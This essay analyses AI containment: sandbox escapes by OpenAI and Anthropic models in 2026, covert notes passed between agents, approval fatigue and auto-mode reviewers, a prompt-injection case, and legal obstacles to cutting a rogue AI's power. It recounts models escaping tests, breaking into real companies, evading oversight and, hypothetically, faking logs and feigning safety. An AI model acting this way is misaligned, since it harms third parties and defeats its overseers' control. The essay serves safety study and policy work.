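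Malware that could only send data out was limited to the tasks its makers had given it. An AI can look around, learn how the staff work and change its plan without any contact with the outside. It may also be able to find software flaws itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recounts how an OpenAI model got out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company using a previously unknown flaw. A security researcher recalls in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that some people dismissed such escapes as science fiction as recently as 2025. An air gap would have cut off the route to the other company, but an AI behind one could still use the same skill to attack any device that staff plug in or the software that displays its results.

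An AI laboratory would also have far more traffic across the air gap than an enrichment plant. Suppose that one crossing in a thousand carries something harmful past the checks. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 5% with one crossing a week, but more than 99% with twenty every working day. A laboratory may therefore reduce its risk more by cutting the number of crossings than by strengthening its physical barriers.

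The AI-box games tested whether a person would knowingly let an AI out, and they excluded tricks by design. In most of the breaches ESET reviewed, the person who bridged the air gap didn't know they were doing it. An engineer who takes a disk of AI-written code to a connected computer is in much the same position as the contractors at Natanz. The AI would not have to persuade the engineer, and a firm resolve never to release it would not help, because the engineer would not think of moving the disk as releasing the AI.

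## The 2026 escapes from test environments

The AI models that escaped test environments in 2026 had no air gap to cross. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left what it called a "highly isolated environment" and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The environment was a sandbox on connected machines.

### How the models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as running a program. For some tasks, the company switched off internet access but let the models install software from a shared internal service. That service was still connected to the internet, and the models found a way to use its connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended access to 26 May, when several research models were in training.

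The service also became a covert channel between agents working on separate tasks, which were supposed to have no contact. From 12 May they left one another notes there, including ways to get online. This case shows why Babcock and colleagues had asked for containers that keep simultaneous experiments from communicating, since once one agent had found a way out, the others didn't have to find their own.

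Staff missed several warnings. An internal team saw the notes and the forbidden internet use in late May, but the people who led the security response in July did not know how significant they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the software service. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed, but by 8 July agents were online again.

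The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which models exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere, and over the weekend of 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Like the imaginary Super Mario player of 2016, they were pursuing a score. Many already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it, so the break-in gained them nothing, according to OpenAI.

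Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unintended access, and the company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

By then the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, taken full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They had also used accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, they had gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring. Another model used material that earlier agents had left behind to give itself administrator access, a problem that Babcock and colleagues' secure reset was meant to prevent.

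OpenAI reported that these events did not affect its customers' data. The company kept looking, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it later acknowledged dozens more incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some, agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

The Hugging Face attack was a breakout but, according to published accounts, did not involve exfiltration of the models' weights. The agents ran code on other companies' servers, but the models directing that code ran on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could stop them.

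### Which models set out to escape

| Incident | Told to escape, chose to, or already connected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, disclosed in April | Told to | The model emailed a researcher and posted details online |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July | Chose to | Break-ins at Hugging Face, at other services and inside OpenAI |
| Irregular's tests, disclosed in July and August | Already connected, by mistake | Claude models broke into three organisations' systems, and an OpenAI model into a website |
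| OpenAI's training sandbox, September | Chose to, through a gap in the network filtering | The model sent questions to a public chatbot |

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) explains that testers had instructed Mythos Preview to attempt an escape. Newstrends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test* also describes the model as following instructions. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, mentions the email that reached the researcher at lunch in a park but omits the instruction, which makes the case sound more like OpenAI's than it was. The test showed that the model could get out of that sandbox, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model would have tried unasked. The model did, however, go further than escaping by publishing the details.

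The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that nobody told OpenAI's models to break out. But OpenAI had told them to attack software, reduced their tendency to refuse, and set them some tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their environment. Some agents read the notes and declined to take part. One hesitated to attack a real company but continued when another agent posted "GO", which it took for permission.

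The hacking test can't be the whole explanation, because another OpenAI model behaved similarly on an ordinary task. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that the company had disclosed a day earlier that it had paused an unreleased model that got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI explained that earlier models stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. The company's example came from a test of how fast a model can train a small AI system, which does not require breaking into anything.

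Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun after OpenAI's disclosure, of 141,006 test runs. Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking skills, had connected its test machines to the internet by mistake, and six runs had reached real organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, Claude got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

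Claude's prompts described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, so it treated real companies as part of the exercise. Bostrom had warned that physical boxes could give their builders a false sense of security. Here the model also wrongly believed it was contained, which made it more dangerous. Faced with evidence that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and continued, Mythos 5 suspected it but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped.

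Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports a fourth case of mistaken internet access, from January, that Anthropic did not find until August.

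### The response and the September incident

After the July discovery, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools on its research clusters, then gradually restored this work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company attributed the changes partly to Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack but whose hacking skills appeared to reach the most serious level in OpenAI's safety policy.

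Under OpenAI's new isolation rule, a break-in to one sandbox or supporting service must not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. Before the rule, a break-in to the software service alone was enough to give that access.

A second barrier helps much less if agents can share their progress. Suppose each attempt on a barrier has a 1% chance of success. With one barrier, a breakout becomes more likely than not after about 69 attempts. With two independent barriers that an agent must pass in a single attempt, it takes about 6,900. But if agents can leave the first barrier open for others, or tell them how to pass it, about 170 attempts are enough. Thousands of agents were working in July, so preventing them from communicating may matter as much as adding a second barrier.

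OpenAI reported that the new requirements caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That monitoring had not covered the tests behind the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI later ran its newer monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

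On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced these measures, a model in training got online during an information-search task. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the model's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this alert was in that class, staff took about five times as long as the rules allow.

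OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to Kahn, the company said the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". OpenAI either had not yet applied the one-break-in rule to that sandbox or had not implemented it properly. The model apparently did little harm, but almost immediate detection had not stopped it. The July attack had already led two members of Congress to propose a law requiring kill switches.

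### Whether tests need a true air gap

Some security experts concluded that sandboxes were no longer good enough for testing models with strong hacking skills. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, saying that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore" because agents will look for weaknesses and move to the next layer. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl thought developers should definitely consider it. Both work for companies that sell security services, but Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, made a similar point. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's had never been truly sealed because it allowed software downloads. Khlaaf used to audit systems in nuclear plants,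 which often have air gaps.

An air gap would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped them from leaving each other notes or taking over any OpenAI systems on the same side of the gap. An air gap might also have prevented Irregular's mistake, since a missing cable is easier to check than a firewall setting. The test program RAND suggested, which constantly tries to contact the internet, would have exposed the mistake quickly.

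The sandbox and the model usually run on different computers, which makes it difficult to isolate the sandbox completely. Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow rules that forbid internet access by default, permit a connection to the model, and require a configuration check before every test. To do without that connection, a tester would need a copy of the weights on its own isolated machines. Each copy would be another target for thieves, so an air gap meant to contain the model could make its weights easier to steal. Testers could instead travel to the developer's own isolated site, but this would be less convenient and would make them less independent.

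A more familiar objection is that an air gap would be slow and expensive. OpenAI's delays came from measures well short of an air gap, which would also require dedicated chips that sit idle between tests. But testing needs far fewer chips than training, and customers don't need access to the model during tests.

The objection that isolated tests are less realistic is harder to answer. The UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access in tests that began on 25 July, so they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute found 19 events in which models from two companies went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Security monitoring caught the activity after three days, and the institute contained it within about an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol did not need to do any of this to complete its task, which weakens the case for leaving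 the connection open. However, a model might do worse on an isolated test because it can't look anything up, and its developer could then underestimate it and release it with weaker safeguards. Anthropic accepts that some tests may need the internet, and says it will work with testers to find out whether they can reliably stop a model that goes too far.

Models also need software, which is why OpenAI had connected its service. A tester could copy the necessary packages onto an isolated machine beforehand, and an old copy may be good enough for a fixed set of tasks, but otherwise somebody has to bring in updates. Missing software may also make a model more likely to attack its container. Axios reports that in one of OpenAI's training runs, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken.

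Other people doubted that any container would be enough for long. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network favoured stronger containment but wanted people to prepare for a time when even the best practices fail. The Center for AI Safety expects more escapes unless companies slow down, because it thinks computer security will take years to catch up. An air gap would help with unknown flaws in network software, but only where companies used it. The first unintended access in May and the September incident both occurred in training environments, so air-gapping only the hacking tests would not have prevented either one.

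## How AI systems were given more access step by step

The models that escaped in 2026 got past barriers their developers wanted to keep. AI companies have also removed many barriers on purpose, and their public assistants are the best-documented case. In less than four years, ChatGPT went from a program that could only write text to an agent that works on its own in people's online accounts.

### From a text box to signed-in agents

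ChatGPT had no web access when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reports that it declined questions about current topics for that reason. DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that could look things up online, but for security reasons had decided not to release it.

OpenAI first widened ChatGPT's access on 23 March 2023, when it began offering plugins, tools that a language model can call, to people on a waiting list. OpenAI's own two plugins let ChatGPT read web pages and run code, and others connected it to companies such as Expedia and Instacart. Users got current information and more dependable calculations. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and code ran in a sandbox without internet access, a restriction OpenAI called "the right initial tradeoff". Its testers had found that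 plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or bypass safety restrictions, so it planned to extend access gradually.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), browsing started reaching all paying subscribers on 12 May. OpenAI switched it off on 3 July because it sometimes reproduced the full text of a web page on request. Three days later, subscribers began to get a tool that runs code. Browsing returned on 27 September. Schwartz, in *ChatGPT Browse with Bing returns after being disabled 3 months ago*, links the suspension to articles behind paywalls and reports that ChatGPT would now identify itself to websites and obey their instructions to automated visitors. OpenAI had already described both measures in March, so it is unclear how much had changed.

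In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. This let it use programs that nobody had adapted for AI. Claude completed only 14.9% of the tasks in a standard test, and Anthropic encouraged developers to begin with low-risk work. OpenAI's Operator, announced in January 2025, worked similarly in a web browser. Users took over to type passwords and payment details, and Operator was supposed to ask before significant actions such as sending an email. OpenAI had also trained it to decline banking transactions.

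The steps came faster in 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that a team can share for long tasks, within limits their organisation sets. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, which can work for hours, use the files and programs on a user's computer, and start scheduled tasks while the user is away. Users approve important actions, administrators can restrict tools and network access, and an AI model reviews some actions before they happen.

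Since 25 August, ChatGPT Work has also been able to use some websites that require a login. The user types the password, which the model never sees, but the agent may stay signed in for later tasks. It must still ask the user before it makes a payment or completes a reservation. On the same day, OpenAI added an option for incoming emails to start a task, so an email from a stranger can now start one.

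### Approving without reading

One safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, became less effective with use. At launch, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users tired of the approval requests within weeks. They approved about 93% of them and paid less attention as they saw more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97% in August.

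Many people stopped answering permission requests altogether. According to The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did this roughly twice as often, although they also interrupted the agent more. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules approving some commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

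Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, so they do object when a question seems worth their time. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, a research company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may do somewhat better.

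Anthropic's solution was auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as an optional preview. It became the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August, and Anthropic planned to extend it to most Claude apps at the end of October.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. It let through 116, while the testers let through 910. Auto mode would therefore be safer unless it led agents to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands. Some increase is likely, because auto mode is meant to let agents work longer without interruption.

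Evidence from real use is encouraging so far. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Why access keeps growing

The benefits of more access show up quickly. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more code changes. The risks are harder to see, because Anthropic reports that better safeguards have steadily made failures less likely while the damage a failure could do keeps growing. By May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

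Each decision to grant more access can look sensible even if the total risk is high. If a company grants ten permissions, and each adds an independent 0.5% chance of a serious incident per year, the total chance is about 4.9% per year. Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, and a company that reviews only the newest permission may miss the danger of combining it with an older one.

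Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could read the files in a folder the user had chosen, and it had to contact Anthropic's servers to function. Outsiders reported that a malicious file in the folder could carry hidden instructions that led Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now blocks requests that do not carry the session's own credentials.

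Developers also loosen containment for convenience. The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no program outside it had the authority to grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent outside and left inside only the code that the agent runs. It also moved out the programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer, partly because they were harder to audit inside. Anthropic judged that moving the agent had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still limits what the code can reach. That may well be right, but a long series of such changes could leave a container weak even though no one decided to weaken it.

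Competition pressures companies to give AI systems more access. DeepMind's caution with Sparrow did not keep web-connected chatbots off the market, and OpenAI offered subscribers browsing less than six months after ChatGPT's launch. Reuters (2026) described the launch of ChatGPT Work as a sign of intensifying competition to sell AI tools for professional use. Once a rival offers a feature, a company that refuses to match it may lose customers without preventing much harm, because those customers can get the feature elsewhere.

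Access is also easier to grant than to withdraw. OpenAI could suspend browsing in 2023 because it was a seven-week-old trial feature. By 2026 nearly every team at OpenAI used ChatGPT Work or the company's programming agent, Codex, and a team at Adobe used Claude to help maintain pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Switching off such agents would interrupt work that people had reorganised around them, and withdrawing access gets harder as society relies more on AI.

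### How NASA got used to a warning sign

Organisations can also come to treat the absence of an accident as proof of safety. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA. Engineers had designed the space shuttle's booster rockets so that hot gas would not damage the rubber seals in their joints. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that the gas had damaged a seal. They studied the problem, concluded that the seals still had enough safety margin, and kept flying. More flights came back with damaged seals, and NASA gradually accepted the damage as a normal risk. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

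Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. By her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. They could not prove that the cold was dangerous, and their managers overruled them. In effect, the burden of proof had shifted from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait.

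Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents overloaded the software service that still had an internet connection, and testing resumed after the security team rebuilt it. Anthropic's change of mind about internal access is harder to classify. The company cites better safeguards and training, which are good reasons if it measured the improvement. But NASA's engineers also had technical reasons to keep flying, so having reasons doesn't rule out drift.

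### What a clean record proves

A simple calculation shows how little a short record can prove. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the probability of 300 trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 1%

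If a system has been used about 300 times without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, though the exact formula is better when there are few trials. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight, which put the upper bound at about 12% per flight.

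This calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. In the Claude Code experiment, human reviewers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that detection rate, a clean record is consistent with about seven times as many failures as the calculation suggests.

| Uses without a known failure | Failures still possible per million uses, if people notice all of them | If people notice 13.6% of them |
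|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 73,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 730 |
| 3 million | 1 | 7 |

Large AI companies can collect millions of uses quickly. More than five million people use Codex every week, so OpenAI could reach the bottom row of the table within days. It is much harder to be sure that people notice the failures. For example, two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into during Irregular's tests learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them.

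The trials also have to be independent. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads could make it do something harmful. The company tried each of 72 scenarios ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at a scenario always have the same result, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the bound is about 4%. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks tailored to the newer ones might succeed more often.

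The bound applies only to the system tested. In the same study, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model with that company's automatic review switched on, so a clean record for one model is poor evidence about another. Earlier results also become less relevant when a system is given new access. When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, it noted that its published data covered only Claude Code. People use the other apps for different tasks, involving different files and accounts.

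Companies often change a model and its access at about the same time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on the day it began releasing GPT-5.6, the model behind it. Nine days after the agent gained access to signed-in websites, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If failures rise after two such changes, it is hard to tell which change caused them. Even if failures don't rise, the earlier record doesn't cover the new model with the new access.

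### The case for widening access in stages

Keeping every AI isolated would avoid these problems but give up most of what people want from it. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) examine how a developer could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They rate isolation as strong on practicality, because it needs no major research advances, and on how much confidence it could provide. They rate it weak on scalability, meaning how well the argument extends to very powerful AI, although one heading in their appendix says "moderate". They give the weak rating because most cognitive tasks require contact with the world, so isolated systems could not automate them. Even if isolation works, a system's owners will have more and more reason to loosen it.

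If access is going to widen anyway, widening it in small steps has advantages. Tests before release miss rare failures because users supply far more inputs than testers can. Testers also have to avoid causing harm, so Operator's outside testers sometimes used mock websites, and OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks. A limited release produces evidence from real use while exposing relatively few people to the problems. In the 2023 browsing trial, for example, OpenAI found a fault, withdrew the feature, and brought it back 12 weeks later.

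A preview period also gives developers time to fix problems. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, looked for attacks that auto mode would miss and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. After Anthropic improved the system, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Clymer and colleagues also argue that a well-designed system has several safeguards, so a catastrophe usually requires several failures at once. If developers change the conditions gradually, they have a chance to notice individual failures becoming more common before those failures coincide. For example, they could slowly increase how long an agent runs without a restart and watch for changes in its behaviour.

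Safe behavior at earlier steps is much weaker evidence that the next step is safe if the AI is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI systems might pretend to be safe and then act together, with no earlier failures to alert developers. After each uneventful step, the developer would be more willing to take the next one, until the AI had enough access to succeed. To address this risk, a developer would have to test whether the AI could cause a catastrophe with the new access if it tried, rather than rely on its past behavior.

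Even without deception, a clean record would not be enough to show that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period for which a system is approved. To show that the risk is this low from a clean record alone, a developer would need about 3,000 such periods, or about 3,000 years if each approval lasts a year.

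### Telling controlled widening from drift

Controlled widening of access and drift can look the same from outside, since both consist of small steps that mostly go well. One difference is whether the company decided beforehand what would make it stop. Before releasing computer use in 2024, Anthropic checked it against the safety levels in its existing policy, which required stronger safeguards at higher levels, and found that Claude remained at Level 2. Such criteria are useful only if a company is prepared to act on a bad result. Anthropic gave some evidence that it is when it held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the damage the model could do.

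Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests, but by then the average user was barely reading them. Auto mode passed easily, and replacing a safeguard that has stopped working is reasonable. However, if each new arrangement only has to be safer than the weakened form of the last one, a company can pass every test and still never reach the level of safety it originally promised. A fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of serious unintended actions per million commands, would stay the same even as earlier safeguards weakened.

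A company also needs a tested way to withdraw access it has granted. Users can switch auto mode off, and administrators can disable it for a whole organisation, but withdrawing a feature from everyone during an emergency is a much bigger operation. OpenAI's training run in September 2026 should have stopped automatically and did not, and a rehearsal can reveal this kind of fault. A company could withdraw a permission for a few hours on a quiet day and see what breaks. If customers could not tolerate even that, the company would learn that it could no longer withdraw the permission in practice.

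Expiry dates would help because someone would have to decide whether to renew each approval. Under the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, approval covers a limited period, and extending it requires a new assessment. Auditors would also keep checking the developer's argument and revoke approval if new evidence undermined it. This puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to continue, where it should have been when the booster company's engineers advised against launching Challenger.

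Finally, a company can relax one safeguard while keeping another strict. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that blocks network access by default and limits which files the agent can change. Because the agent could work freely inside those limits, permission requests fell by 84%. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks whether actions match the user's instructions would not have caught this, because the instructions came from the user. A block on unapproved network connections would have stopped the transfer, unless someone had added that address to the approved list to save time.

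## Stopping an AI by cutting its electricity

A company that can't withdraw an AI's access, or finds that the AI has obtained access nobody gave it, can still try to switch off the machines. Pulling the plug works for a single computer in a known room. But Colgan and colleagues concluded that if an AI escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials in the US could legally cut its power fast enough.

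A white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, which studies energy policy, describes mainly legal obstacles to cutting off an AI's electricity. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the US grid don't account for an industrial site that officials need to disconnect urgently, or for a computing facility whose activity could suddenly affect people thousands of miles away.

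### A ladder with power on the last rung

Colgan and colleagues place cutting the power last on a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and most costly. The first three columns of the table below summarise their ladder. The last column adds what else each response would probably interrupt, because broader interventions may cause more disruption, as Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, point out.

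| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail | What else it would interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | Nothing |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily or cancel credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about | Other work that uses the same accounts |
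| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control | Every customer's use of the model |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Other customers' computing in the building |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable | Other traffic on the same lines |
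| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad | Anything at the site without backup power |

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has an owner with technical control of the switch, who may not be the company that built the AI. A switch at any level can be narrow or broad. At the physical level, for example, someone could disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. The operator of a building can usually turn off one customer's machines, while the utility controls only the supply to the site. An operator can therefore cut electricity fairly precisely, but a government can do so only crudely.

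Cutting grid power matters only if the other responses have failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why they might: the developer refuses to act, the developer can't act, the AI has turned the developer's own systems against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could cause all four by deceiving or threatening people and falsifying what they see on their monitors. Multiplying the probabilities as if the four were independent would therefore understate the chance of them happening together.

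The worked scenario concerns a moderately dangerous system. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented machines in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies house their computers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the original developer no control over the modified model or its hardware, so the developer can't shut it down.

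Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and soon nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders do. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the AI feeds it false logs.

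Colgan and colleagues chose this case because the hardware is in an identifiable place and the danger is serious but doesn't threaten civilisation. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a worse emergency, but here they would probably have to persuade the building's operator or a judge. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions that anyone issuing a shutdown order needs to answer, including who owns the switch, how to reach them, and how to verify that the shutdown worked. In the scenario, the firm's logs would be useless for verification. An electricity meter on the rented machines would be better evidence, provided someone reads it in person.

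### When data centres in northern Virginia left the grid

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is backup power, which they say kept data centres running in two recent events. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic United States, has recorded at least three such events since 2024, all in the part of Virginia that the utility Dominion Energy serves.

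The largest was on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt transmission line out of service at 7:56 a.m. The grid's protective equipment worked as intended, but nearby data centres switched to their own power in response to the disturbance. The American Public Power Association reports that this first removed 2,970 megawatts of demand. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, and more data centres switched to their own power. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, which implies that the second wave was about 830 megawatts.

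PJM puts each of the two earlier events, on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025, at about 1,500 megawatts. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025) reports that in the 2024 event, 60 data centres outside Washington dropped off the grid together and started their generators. They belong to a cluster of more than 200 that occupies about 30 square miles and uses roughly as much electricity as Boston.

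The data centres disconnected without being ordered to, and Emanuel Bernabeu of the grid operator PJM complained that they were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, warns in its *Incident Review* that operators should expect such losses as more data centres connect. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects rules soon that would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. Such rules would steady the grid, but the sites would still have their generators if the government deliberately cut them off.

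These events are about as close as anyone has come to a large-scale test of cutting the power to data centres, and the data centres kept running. Their owners have spent more money preparing for the loss of grid power than for any other failure. An AI running in one of these buildings might not have detected the outage unless it was monitoring the power equipment, in which case the switch to generators would have been a warning.

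Backup power can also keep a data centre running for a day. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a small data centre in Virginia that makes its own electricity and had no grid connection for a utility to cut. When its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July, it ran on diesel generators. The article also reports that the analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 planned or existing projects that rely mainly on power made on site, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. To stop one of these from outside, officials would have to close a gas pipeline and then either wait for the diesel to run out or stop diesel deliveries.

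Turning off a power station, as Brian Clegg suggested in 2014, would be worse. Most nearby homes and small businesses have no generators, so a regional blackout would cut their power immediately while the data centres kept running on backup generators.

The obvious remedy is a switch inside the site that disconnects the batteries and generators as well as the grid, like the one in the Guillotine design. But an official can use it only with the operator's cooperation or the legal power to enter the building, which moves the problem from the sixth rung of the ladder back to the fourth.

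### How few machines one copy needs

Another of the five failures is that nobody can find the AI. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than the sites that could train one.

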